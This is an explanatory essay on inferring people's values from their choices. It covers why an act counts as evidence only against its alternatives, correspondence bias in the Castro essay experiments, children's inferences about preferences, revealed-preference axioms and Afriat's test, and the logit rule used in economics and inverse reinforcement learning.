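# Inferring human values from behaviour: the role of choice and counterfactual alternatives

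## What behaviour is supposed to show about values

Inferring values from behaviour means trying to work out what a person cares about from what they do. Everyone does this informally. Economists have turned it into a statistical method for estimating what consumers want, psychologists study how ordinary people do it, and since about 2000 AI researchers have written programs meant to infer a person's goal from their movements during a task. In each field, an act counts as evidence because the person chose it, and a choice seems to require that the person could have done something else. The meaning of "could have" is less clear than it looks, especially if the laws of nature settle in advance what everybody does.

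A simple example illustrates most of the difficulties in inferring values from behaviour. A woman orders tea in a café, and an observer concludes that she prefers tea to coffee.

The observer heard a few words and saw a cup arrive, but did not see what the woman likes. To infer that, the observer makes unstated assumptions about how the order came about. The woman cares about certain things, perhaps the taste of a drink or a good night's sleep. She also believes that the café sells both drinks and that its tea is drinkable. Her values and beliefs together lead her to decide on tea, and so she orders it. The observer sees only the order and reasons backwards from it, asking which values would have led such a person to order tea.

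Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, made this backward step precise. They start with a model that predicts a person's choice from their preferences and options, then infer the preferences from the choice using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In an invented example, an observer who doesn't know which drink the woman prefers gives tea and coffee a probability of one half each. The observer also assumes that people who prefer tea order it nine times in ten, while people who prefer coffee order tea twice in ten. When she orders tea, preferring tea gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and preferring coffee a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The probability that she prefers tea rises from 50 per cent to 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. This result depends heavily on the guesses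 about how often people order against their own taste, which the observer did not get from watching her.

Such guesses usually assume that people tend to do what they expect will get them what they want, given their values and beliefs. Psychologists call this the principle of rational action. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* uses it to explain why even one action can shift an observer's estimate of what is in someone's mind. The principle allows for mistakes. In one experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants did not expect other people to pick the best option every time, so 0.2 is a more realistic figure than zero for the coffee drinker who orders tea.

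### The basic terms

Here, a *value* is something a person cares about that helps produce their decisions. This definition is loose, but there is no agreed precise one. In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, a plan for research towards beneficial superintelligent AI, Gordon Seidoh Worley (2020) settled for "stuff people care about" and added that people use what they care about to make decisions. Worley went on to model values as the inputs to a decision process, a stronger claim that not everyone accepts. The woman in the café might value the taste of tea, or sleep.

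A *preference* is a person's ranking of one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as an evaluation that belongs to somebody and compares things, not a belief about facts. So "she prefers tea to coffee" does not mean that tea is better, or even that she likes tea. She may dislike both drinks and dislike coffee more. The statement also leaves out the reason for her preference. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Similarly, the woman may prefer tea for its taste or because coffee keeps her awake, and an observer cannot tell which from one order.

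A *policy* is a rule specifying what a person does in each situation, either with certainty or with given probabilities. Her policy might be to drink tea on nine cold mornings out of ten, coffee on the tenth, and iced water whenever it is hot. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.) A policy describes behaviour, including behaviour in situations that never come up, but doesn't include the reasons for it.

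The *reward function*, a numerical score for situations and acts that represents what a person values, supplies reasons of a sort for their choices. In the framework that Rawat and Rust survey, a person picks the act with the largest expected total of present and future reward, with future reward counting for less. Suppose the woman gains 3 points from coffee at the counter but loses 4 points tonight through lost sleep, while tea gives her 2 points and doesn't affect her sleep. If a point tonight is worth 0.9 of a point now, coffee totals 3 − (0.9 × 4) = −0.6 and tea totals 2, so she orders tea even though she enjoys coffee more. The observer correctly predicted her choice that day but was wrong about which drink she likes the taste of.

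A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If the café had run out of tea, she would have ordered coffee."

*Determinism* is the thesis that the complete past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws together already entailed that the woman would order tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism and predictability, which people often confuse with it. Fatalism is the belief that an event will happen no matter what anyone does, so the woman would have been served tea even if she had asked for soup. Under determinism, her asking may be one of the events through which the past leads to the tea. Determinism also doesn't make her order predictable, since no finite observer inside the world could have calculated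 it from the facts of 1900. Whether determinism is true, and whether anyone could find out, are open questions.

*Compatibilism* is the view that free choice or the ability to do otherwise can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist can grant that the woman's order followed from the state of the world in 1900 and still hold that she chose her tea freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), some compatibilists argue that she was able to order coffee even in a determined world, while others argue that free choice never required that ability.

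### Who makes the inference, and why

Economists came to rely on choices partly because they had no better way to measure what people value. In the nineteenth century, most economists explained decisions by how much pleasure people expected. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should use only rankings. Economists call a preference they infer from what someone chose when something else was available a *revealed preference*.

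One use for it is prediction, such as whether the woman will switch to coffee if the city puts a new tax on tea. We can tell from her past orders only if tea prices have changed before. Rawat and Rust give a similar, real example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences that would explain how Danes bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, could raise total revenue from cars, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

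A government that changed the taxes could measure the revenue and emissions afterwards. It could not check in the same way whether people were better off, in the sense of getting more of what they value, because that judgement depends on the inferred preferences themselves. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, examines a case where the judgement goes wrong, when the act of choosing itself makes a person feel guilty, proud or anxious. If the woman orders tea because a friend who disapproves of coffee is sitting opposite, her order reflects her wish to avoid the friend's disapproval as well as her opinion of the drinks.

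Psychologists, by contrast, want to explain how people judge one another, so they study the observer in the café, and the woman is only the stimulus. Their theory can be right about the observer's reasoning even when the observer is wrong about her. People begin to reason about others' preferences early in life. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* recounts that children recognise by about 18 months that other people can have preferences unlike their own, and that preschoolers can infer a preference when someone's picks from a collection differ from what random picking would produce. The paper also gives a practical reason for making these inferences, which is that a newcomer deciding whose choices to copy needs to know who has similar tastes.

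People also infer more than tastes from behaviour. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, describe a woman who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer infers that she prefers Mexican food and that she knew the truck was there. If she and a companion then bite from the same burrito, the observer may infer that they are close, though they may have been very hungry or lacked a knife. Chen and colleagues built a model that explains an action jointly by desire, physical effort and the discomfort of contact, so that learning about one changes what the action implies about the others. In six experiments, 1,554 participants read short stories about pairs of people, and the model captured their inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. Similarly, someone who orders tea in the café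 may like tea, believe the coffee is bad, or want to be polite to the person paying.

AI researchers need to infer values from behaviour because values are hard to write down. Machines are commonly trained by reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For chess, a programmer can state the reward in a line: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody can state the reward so simply for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from earlier work. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A machine can then train on that function and act sensibly in situations that the people it learned from never faced. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million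 Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Most such methods assume that the person is already close to getting the most reward available. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, instead consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film watcher who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. They assume only that the learner's average shortfall against the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then learn which option is best for that person, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee recovering how much the person values each option. If the woman is new to both drinks and settles on tea after trying them, the observer may learn that tea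 is her favourite but never learn how much more she likes it than the other drink.

### The puzzle

All of this work treats an act as the outcome of a decision. Worley's research agenda of 23 March 2020 does too, describing deciding as the process that leads to one action rather than another possible one. In a comment on the agenda, Charlie Steiner objected that causing events is not enough to count as acting, and that the account needed some notion of "could have done something else".

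The comment led Worley to state a puzzle at the start of April 2020. People try to infer values from behaviour, which lies downstream of them. They call what happens in between "deciding", which implies that there was a choice to make. But Worley also strongly believed that, from any one person's point of view, the world could not have turned out differently, so perhaps there was no choice to make.

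If tea was the only thing the woman in the café could have ordered that morning, it is not obvious why her order shows anything about what she values. A ball that rolls into a ditch also does the only thing it could, and its rolling there does not show that it values being in the ditch.

An observer who infers a woman's preferences from her order in a café may assume that she could have ordered coffee instead. This might mean that coffee was on sale and she had the money, that she would have ordered it if she had preferred it, or that she could have ordered it given exactly the same past, including the state of her brain. Only the third meaning contradicts determinism outright, and the observer may not need to assume anything that strong.

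The other question is whether a deterministic world contains whatever the inference needs. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people could do otherwise if determinism is true, mostly because they wanted to know whether people are free and whether they deserve praise or blame. The observer only wants to know which drink she prefers, and an ability to do otherwise that is too weak to justify blame might still be enough for that.

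## Why an act is evidence of values only against its alternatives

The observer in the café went from 50 to about 82 per cent confidence that the woman prefers tea because people who prefer tea order it more often than people who prefer coffee do. If the café sold only tea and everyone who came in ordered something, she would order tea with probability 1 whichever drink she preferred. Both weights would be 0.5 × 1, so the probability that she prefers tea would stay at 50 per cent and the observer would learn nothing about her taste from the order.

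What matters is the ratio between the two probabilities. When coffee is on sale, tea lovers are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely as coffee lovers to order tea, so the order multiplies the odds that she is a tea lover by 4.5. When she can do only one thing, the ratio is 1 whatever she values, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds where they were. This holds however confident the observer was beforehand. (It does assume that she knows there is no coffee. Someone who wrongly thinks she is choosing is a harder case.)

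A second option doesn't help if nobody would take it. If the café offers tea or dishwater, tea lovers and coffee lovers both order tea nearly every time, so the ratio is close to 1 again.

But few situations leave a person only one possible act. The woman in the tea-only café can walk out. Suppose that nine in ten tea lovers stay and order, but only six in ten coffee lovers do. Her order then raises the probability that she prefers tea from 50 per cent to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. This is weaker evidence than before, and it comes from comparing tea with leaving.

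These figures describe what a woman would do if she had a certain preference. The calculation compares a tea lover with a coffee lover. It doesn't address whether this woman, given her actual tastes, might have ordered something else.

People who have never seen Bayes's rule reason in much the same way. Jern and colleagues gave students 47 cards, each showing which bag of sweets somebody had picked and which bags that person had passed over. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. They ranked the five cards with only one bag lowest. Just above these, they placed eight cards on which every bag contained that sweet, which are equally uninformative, though less obviously so. They ranked highest a card on which someone took that sweet alone and turned down four others.

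The Bayesian model's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking. Jern and colleagues also tried half of the calculation, using only how likely each pick would be if the person liked the sweet best and ignoring how likely the pick was overall. That ranking correlated at −0.51 with the students'. It goes wrong particularly on the one-bag cards, because everyone is certain to take the only bag, whether or not they love the sweet.

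### What the chosen option had and the others lacked

Psychologists had worked out a non-probabilistic version of this idea by 1965. Jones and Davis described correspondent inference, in which an observer explains an act by a trait or attitude of the same description, such as "he dominated the meeting because he is dominant". To judge when an act supports such an inference, they looked for effects that the chosen act has and the rejected options lack, since an effect that every option shares cannot explain why the person picked one of them.

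In the café, tea and coffee are both hot and cost the same, so the woman's order doesn't show that she wanted something warm or was short of money. Tea differs from coffee in taste and caffeine, so either could explain her order. If the menu also offers decaffeinated coffee and she still orders tea, wanting less caffeine doesn't explain why she turned down the decaf, and taste becomes the better explanation. Her order is the same in both cases, but the longer menu rules out more reasons for it, provided she noticed the decaf.

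Jones and Davis's approach yields rules of thumb that can conflict. Newtson tested two of them in 1974 by describing people who chose between babysitting for a professor, going to the beach and covering a friend's shift in the library. One rule is that the fewer attractions the chosen option has, the surer an observer can be about which of them mattered. Choosing to babysit is weaker evidence that someone wanted to win the professor's favour if babysitting would also give him time to study. The other rule is that the more attractions a person gives up, the more he must have wanted what he chose.

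Jern and colleagues repeated the study with sweets and 160 online participants, and included a case in which Newtson's rules disagree. Lee takes a bag with sweet X and one other sweet, and turns down two bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and turns down two bags of one sweet each. Lee gave up more, but Rachel's bag contained nothing else that could have attracted her, so the rules don't settle who likes X more. The probability calculation favours Rachel. If the observer knows nothing about their tastes, each pick has a one-in-three chance. A strong liking for X raises the chance of Rachel's pick more, because X is all of her bag and only half of Lee's. Participants also leaned towards Rachel, as Newtson's had towards the equivalent person. Only 20 people judged each pair of choices, which was enough to establish the direction of these judgements but not to compare their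 sizes.

Correspondent inference also depends on what the observer already expected. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, give the example of a vote for prohibition. If everyone favours prohibition and the observer knows it, the observer learns nothing new about a voter from one more vote in favour, even if voting against was easy. They therefore predicted that whether a person was free to do otherwise should matter a lot when the act is surprising and very little when it is expected.

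### Essays written to order

To test the prediction, Jones and Harris had 51 students at Duke University each read a short exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The exam question had told the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, to criticise it, or to choose either side. The readers then filled in an attitude questionnaire as they thought the writer would honestly have done. Scores could range from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). The readers' own attitudes averaged about 32 on this scale.

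When the writer had been free to choose a side, readers of the pro-Castro essay put the writer's true attitude at 59.62 on average, and readers of the anti-Castro essay put it at 17.38. When the exam question had dictated the side, the averages were 44.10 and 22.87. So readers took the instruction into account, lowering their estimate by about 15 points for the surprising essay and raising it by about 5 for the expected one. The difference between these two shifts was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

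A second experiment, with 97 students and a speech for a college debate, gave a clearer result. Freedom to choose a side raised the estimated attitude from 41.33 to 57.67 for the pro-Castro speech and hardly changed it for the anti-Castro one. In the third experiment, listeners heard recorded speeches about racial segregation and rated the speaker's attitude from 15 (strongly for) to 105 (strongly against). When a speaker from New Jersey defended segregation, they rated him 59.73 if he had been told to and 37.65 if he had chosen to. When he opposed it, the ratings were 89.50 and 90.06 respectively. The prediction failed for a speaker from Georgia, where freedom affected the ratings for both speeches. Jones and Harris suggested afterwards that listeners had no firm expectation about a Southern student's views. Southern students at Duke did disagree among themselves about segregation more than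 Northern students did.

One result in all three experiments seems to conflict with the probability argument. If the writer had to defend Castro, the essay should have been no evidence of the writer's views, and readers of the two dictated essays should have given the same estimate. Their estimates were 21 points apart, compared with 42 points under free choice, so the instruction removed only half the gap. In the other experiments, the gap fell from 35 points to 18 for the debate, from 52 to 30 for the Northern speaker and from 52 to 25 for the Southern one. Either dictated essays do contain evidence about their writers, or readers are mistaken in treating them as evidence.

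### What a forced act still reveals

An essay written to defend an assigned side still gives some evidence of the student's views, because the student chooses the arguments and the tone. Almost every student told to defend Castro will write a defence, but not all will write a convincing one. Suppose one student in ten supports Castro, and supporters write a convincing defence 60 per cent of the time and opponents 30 per cent. A convincing defence then raises the probability that the writer is a supporter from 10 to about 18 per cent.

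In the debate experiment, Jones and Harris also tested what happens when someone doesn't fully comply with instructions. Some readers saw a speech that mixed arguments for and against Castro. They rated the debater's attitude toward Castro at 33.00 if he had been told to defend Castro, and at about 40 if he had been told to attack him. The speech was the same in both cases, so the ratings differed because of the speech he had been told to give and hadn't.

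The time a person takes to decide can also be evidence of what they value. *It's not all about choices* describes an experiment in which 46 participants watched other people decide how to allocate money between themselves and somebody else. Even when participants could see only how long each decision took, they learned how much the deciders cared about the other person's share. Similarly, a customer in the tea-only café who orders tea at once probably likes it more than one who hesitates for a minute.

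People may have chosen the situations that constrain them. Jones and Harris pointed out that the debater could have refused the assignment, pushed for another topic or left the team. Similarly, a woman who walks past a coffee shop to reach a tea-only café gives evidence about her tastes before she orders, though much less if a friend picked the café.

Sabini and colleagues (2001), as recounted by Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), argued that pressure from a situation often works through something the person cares about. A student told to defend Castro may reveal nothing about their own view of him, but may reveal a wish to please whoever gave the instruction. This seems right, and it means that whether the act was forced depends on which value the observer is asking about. The student could have refused and failed the exam, so complying is evidence about how much they care about passing.

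These cases all fit the rule that an act is evidence of values only against its alternatives. The debater could have argued less willingly, the decider could have answered faster, and the student could have refused. An observer who says that somebody "had no choice" has usually described the act too coarsely to include such alternatives.

### Reading too much into forced acts

The evidence in a dictated essay is probably too weak to explain a gap of 21 points. Jones and Harris wrote essays of roughly C+ quality, with a few familiar arguments that many opponents of Castro could have produced. In the segregation experiment, the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments, and the gap was still there. Readers had also noticed the instruction. In the debate experiment, those who read a dictated pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.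 Some readers first wrote a dictated speech themselves, so that they knew how it felt, but this made no systematic difference.

The mixed speeches provide further evidence of a mistake. Readers thought that a debater who was told to attack Castro but gave a balanced speech was no more favourable to Castro than a debater who was told to defend Castro and did so. Yet only the first debater departed from his instructions in Castro's favour.

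Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias: observers attribute an act to the person's attitudes or character even when the situation is enough to explain it. The averages hide a lot of disagreement among readers. Estimates for the dictated pro-Castro essay varied far more than those for any other essay in the first experiment, and Jones and Harris concluded that some readers had dismissed it almost entirely while others took it nearly at face value. Critics objected that the early experiments might have produced the effect artificially. *The rocky road from acts to dispositions* (Jones, 1979) reviewed this criticism and found the effect remarkably robust and easy to replicate. It also appears when people have a reason to be accurate. In *Correspondence Bias*, participants whose payoffs depended on their investment decisions struggled to separate a fund's performance from the market's.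 Presenting the market information in a form that was easier to process helped those most prone to the error.

The error may lie in people's assumptions rather than their reasoning. An observer could apply Bayes's rule correctly and still get these results by assuming that students can easily dodge an instruction, or that only a supporter could think of three arguments for Castro. In the café example, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a coffee lover has a 0.5 chance of ordering tea when coffee is off the menu and the true chance is 1. The observer would calculate correctly from that assumption but end up too confident that the woman likes tea.

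Walker and colleagues discuss another defence, that overreading people's behaviour may be sensible if missing a real trait is worse than imagining a false one. They compare it to repeatedly checking a phone that hasn't vibrated while waiting for an important call. That could explain why the habit persists, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate, and an observer who wants to know what a person values needs accurate estimates.

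### How early people notice a missing alternative

Even infants are sensitive to alternatives. *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* reviews experiments in which infants repeatedly watched an agent approach one object, either with or without a second object present. The agent then approached a different object. Infants looked longer at this change, a standard sign of surprise, only if the second object had been there from the start. They seem to have treated the earlier approaches as showing a preference only when the agent could have chosen another object.

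Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) varied the proportion of alternatives available to a puppet when it chose toys. They showed 3- and 4-year-olds a box of toys and a puppet called Squirrel, who looked inside and took out five red discs. The box contained only red discs for some children, half red discs for others and 18 per cent red discs for the rest, with blue flowers making up the remainder. Each child then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked from a red disc, a blue flower and an unfamiliar yellow cylinder. The children did this twice, with different toys. On average, they picked the toy that Squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box had contained nothing else, 1.29 times when it had made up half the box and 1.67 times when it had made up 18 per cent.

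The odds of drawing five red discs by chance fit this pattern. Someone who grabs toys without looking will get five red discs every time from the first box, about once in 32 tries from the second and about once in 5,300 from the third. The less likely Squirrel is to get five discs by chance, the stronger the evidence that Squirrel prefers them.

The children who saw the box of discs should have picked a disc no more often than either other toy, or 0.67 times out of two on average. Their average of 0.96 was not reliably different from chance. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) suggests that, if the difference was real, the children may have considered that Squirrel could have taken nothing. Adding this unseen option to the paper's statistical model of the children's reasoning improved its fit to the results. The paper also predicts that the leaning towards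 discs would disappear if children knew that Squirrel had to take something. A simpler possible explanation is that Squirrel played happily with the toys after taking them out, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* reports. A child could infer from this that Squirrel liked them, whatever was in the box.

Children this young also probably don't work with proportions as such. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* reports that 3- and 4-year-olds did no better than chance when they had to use the mix of objects in two boxes to pick the more promising sample. To understand Squirrel, children may have needed only a rough impression that the puppet had ignored a lot of flowers. A similar result with even younger children makes the basic finding more credible. When someone pulls three toy frogs in a row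 from a box of mostly ducks, 20-month-olds infer a preference for frogs, but they don't if the box holds mostly or only frogs.

A single act can be enough to infer a preference. In *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (Pesowski, Denison and Friedman, 2016), 3- and 4-year-olds heard stories in which a character took a worse toy and left a better one. The children were more likely to think the character preferred the worse toy if the character took it than if the character took neither. They did not draw this conclusion from a constrained action.

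Older children don't always do so well. A constraint that never changes is easy to stop noticing, and Amemiya and colleagues found that children took constraints into account more if they had first watched people with a wider choice. Stereotypes also make children more likely to overlook constraints. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, 246 children aged 5 to 10 judged choices such as a girl playing with a doll. Most of them inferred a preference even when the girl had nothing else to play with. She may have liked dolls, but the children couldn't have learned that from watching her.

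### Rewards, costs and doing nothing

Many alternatives are open to a person but expensive, tiring or embarrassing. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people account for this from early childhood by assuming that others weigh rewards against costs. On this view, an observer expects a person to estimate the reward of each possible plan, subtract the cost of carrying it out, and usually follow the plan with the largest positive result. If every plan has a negative result, the observer expects the person to do nothing. The observer then works backwards from what the person did to the rewards and costs that would explain it.

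Counting choices can give a different answer from considering the effort each option required. In an experiment with five-year-olds, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet chose each food once, but the children said it preferred crackers. A made-up example shows why their answer is sensible. If crackers are worth 5 to the puppet and cookies 4, and the effort of reaching either subtracts 1, the puppet should choose crackers, by 4 to 3. If the effort of reaching the crackers rises to 3, it should choose cookies, by 3 to 2, even though its tastes haven't changed.

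Children can also infer that someone is unable to do something without seeing them try. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked both equally. The experimenters put the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. Neither puppet had tried to climb, but when asked which one couldn't, children picked the one that preferred crackers and so had a reason to climb.

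The theory also explains why some acts reveal more than others. If the woman crosses the city in the rain for a cup of tea, she must value tea a lot, whereas she may like it only slightly if she accepts a cup that is already in front of her. Turning down that cup suggests that she doesn't care for tea, while declining to cross the city shows very little. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that two-year-olds make a similar distinction about kindness. The toddlers watched one puppet get a musical toy to play on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The toddlers preferred to play with the skilful puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

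Squirrel's choices from the boxes fit the same account if searching takes effort. A puppet that doesn't care which toy it gets should take whatever is on top, and finding five red discs in a box of mostly flowers would require some digging. The account also covers the tea-only café, because doing nothing is always one of the plans. An order there shows that the customer thought tea was worth the price and the wait, but not that they prefer tea to coffee.

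Jara-Ettinger and colleagues offer this as a theory of how observers think, and they accept that real people often fail to maximise anything, especially in economic decisions. They compare observers' reasoning to everyday intuitions about physics, which are wrong in detail but good enough for catching a ball. Their experiments don't test that comparison, because the puppets had only the tastes the experimenters gave them. The children's answers could therefore match the theory without showing how often such reasoning is right about real people.

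Inferring values from effort can go wrong in two obvious ways. Observers normally assume that a person puts up with the effort to get the outcome, but the same behaviour would also fit someone who values the effort itself. A woman who climbs a hill to a teahouse every Sunday may love tea, or she may love the climb and drink tea because that is what the teahouse serves. Observers may also assume that other people find a task as hard as they do. Someone who finds the hill easy may conclude that a friend who won't come along doesn't care for tea, when the friend has a bad knee.

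## How choices are turned into a measure of value

The children and students in these experiments judged what other people liked without writing down a rule. An economist predicting the effect of a tax, or a programmer building a machine to act on someone's behalf, needs an explicit rule for turning choices into rankings or numbers. The oldest rule gives only rankings and works only for people who are perfectly consistent. Later rules give numbers and allow for inconsistency, but require stronger assumptions about what causes it.

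### Rankings from consistent choices

A *choice set* is the collection of alternatives that an observer assumes a person chose from, including the one she took. A *choice function* lists what a person would take from every choice set. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) gives the standard condition under which such a list amounts to a ranking. Under this condition, a person who takes one thing when a second is available never takes the second when the first is available. If the woman in the café picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, she must still pick tea when the café runs out of juice. Paul Samuelson introduced this condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, in 1938. Someone who obeys it on every possible menu behaves as if she had a ranking and always took the highest-ranked item on offer.

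Economists mostly apply the axiom to shopping, where prices and income fix the choice set. Suppose Ana has 10 to spend each week on packets of tea and coffee. In week one, tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and she buys six packets of tea and two of coffee. In week two the prices are reversed, and she buys two of tea and six of coffee. Each basket cost 10 when she bought it, but would have cost 14 at the other week's prices (12 for the six packets and 2 for the other two). In neither week could she afford the other week's basket, so her purchases don't show which of the two she prefers. She may have switched from mostly tea to mostly coffee because the prices changed, even if her tastes did not.

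Suppose Ben spends 10 each week on tea and coffee. In week one, tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2, and he buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In week two the prices are swapped, and he buys four of tea and two of coffee. Each week he could have bought the other week's basket for 8, so his choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. No fixed ranking on which more is better can explain both purchases. His tastes may have changed between the two weeks, but the axiom assumes that they didn't.

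The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so an observer who sees only some of the possible choices can miss an inconsistency. Suppose the woman picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No two of these choices conflict. The conflict would show if the café offered all three drinks at once, because she would have to pick one she had turned down in a pair, but the café may never offer all three. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker therefore proposed the strong axiom, which forbids such cycles of any length.

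Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem using a third, generalised axiom. This axiom allows ties between baskets but forbids any circle in which the person turned down a strictly cheaper basket at some step. Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a numerical score for baskets that rises with the quantities in them and ranks every purchase as the best basket the person could afford. Economists call such a score a utility function.

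The proof also supplies a test that a computer can run quickly. The test tries to assign each purchase a score and a positive number for how much an extra unit of money was worth at the time. Any other purchase's score may exceed this one's by at most its extra cost at this one's prices, multiplied by that number. When Ana bought each basket, the other would have cost 4 more. If a unit of money is worth 1 in both weeks, the two scores may differ by up to 4 in either direction. The week-one basket could score 3 and the week-two basket 0, or the reverse, and both fit her choices. When Ben bought each basket, the other would have cost 2 less, so each would have to score lower than the other, which is impossible.

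The test depends on the assumption that more is better. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything, so without this assumption, giving every basket the same score would fit any list of purchases, including Ben's.

### How consistent people are

Few people pass such a test perfectly. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested 1,182 Dutch adults online. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account, with a new exchange rate between the two. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants were paid 25 cents a point for one randomly chosen round.

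To measure how inconsistent someone's choices were, the researchers used an index Afriat proposed in 1972. They shrank every budget by the same fraction, so that fewer alternatives counted as affordable, until no violations remained. Ben's index would be 0.8, because the baskets he turned down cost 8 out of his 10. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average. Only 22.8 per cent had no violations at all, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. These simulated people averaged 0.659, and all of them violated the axiom. The real participants were therefore much more consistent than random choosers, though most were not choosing by one fixed ranking.

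A high score doesn't show that the ranking reflects what somebody cares about. A participant who always put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, even though this often meant buying the more expensive account when both were equally likely to pay. Twenty-nine people did almost exactly this with one of the two accounts. The colours should not have mattered, so Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped, then recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733. Rubinstein and Salant describe a similar case, in which an employer receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the top one without reading either. An observer would infer that the employer consistently prefers candidate A to candidate B.

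Conversely, someone can break the weak axiom while following a sensible method. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a traveller who first crosses out any hotel that costs more and has fewer stars than another, then picks the one she likes best of the rest. Suppose she likes the Castle best, then the Albion, then the Bristol, but the Bristol is cheaper than the Castle and has more stars. Offered the Albion and the Castle, she takes the Castle. Offered all three, she crosses out the Castle because of the Bristol and takes the Albion. Adding the Bristol has reversed her choice between the other two, which the axiom forbids. An observer who knew her method could still work out from enough choices which hotels she crosses out and how she ranks the rest.

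### Why choices look random

A woman who orders tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two evidently leans towards tea, and it would be useful to know how strongly. The weak axiom seems too strict here, because by its standard an observer could not report any preference between the two drinks.

Economists kept the assumption that she always picks the best option and attributed the randomness to what the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust trace this solution to work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and Rust's own in 1987. Unlike the observer, she knows how she slept, how cold her hands are and who is waiting at the office. On any given morning, each drink is therefore worth its usual value to her plus a shock, positive or negative, that only she knows about. She orders the drink with the higher total. Her orders look like random draws to the observer, who knows at most the usual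 values.

The odds in the lottery depend on how the shocks are distributed. McFadden's model uses the Gumbel distribution, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution, and assumes that the shocks to different options are independent. Apart from a constant that centres the shocks on zero and makes no difference here, the probability that a shock is smaller than x is

exp(−exp(−x/s)),

where s sets how large the shocks typically are. Let d be the usual value of tea minus the usual value of coffee. She orders tea when the shock to coffee is smaller than the shock to tea plus d. If the shock to tea is e, the probability of this is exp(−exp(−(e + d)/s)). Writing u for exp(−e/s) and k for exp(−d/s) turns this into exp(−ku). Under the Gumbel assumption, u takes values from zero upwards with density exp(−u), so averaging over all possible shocks to tea means integrating exp(−u) × exp(−ku) from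 zero to infinity. The result is 1/(1 + k), or

probability of tea = exp(value of tea/s) / [exp(value of tea/s) + exp(value of coffee/s)].

Each additional drink on the menu adds a term to the denominator. Economists call this formula the logit rule, and machine-learning researchers call it *softmax*.

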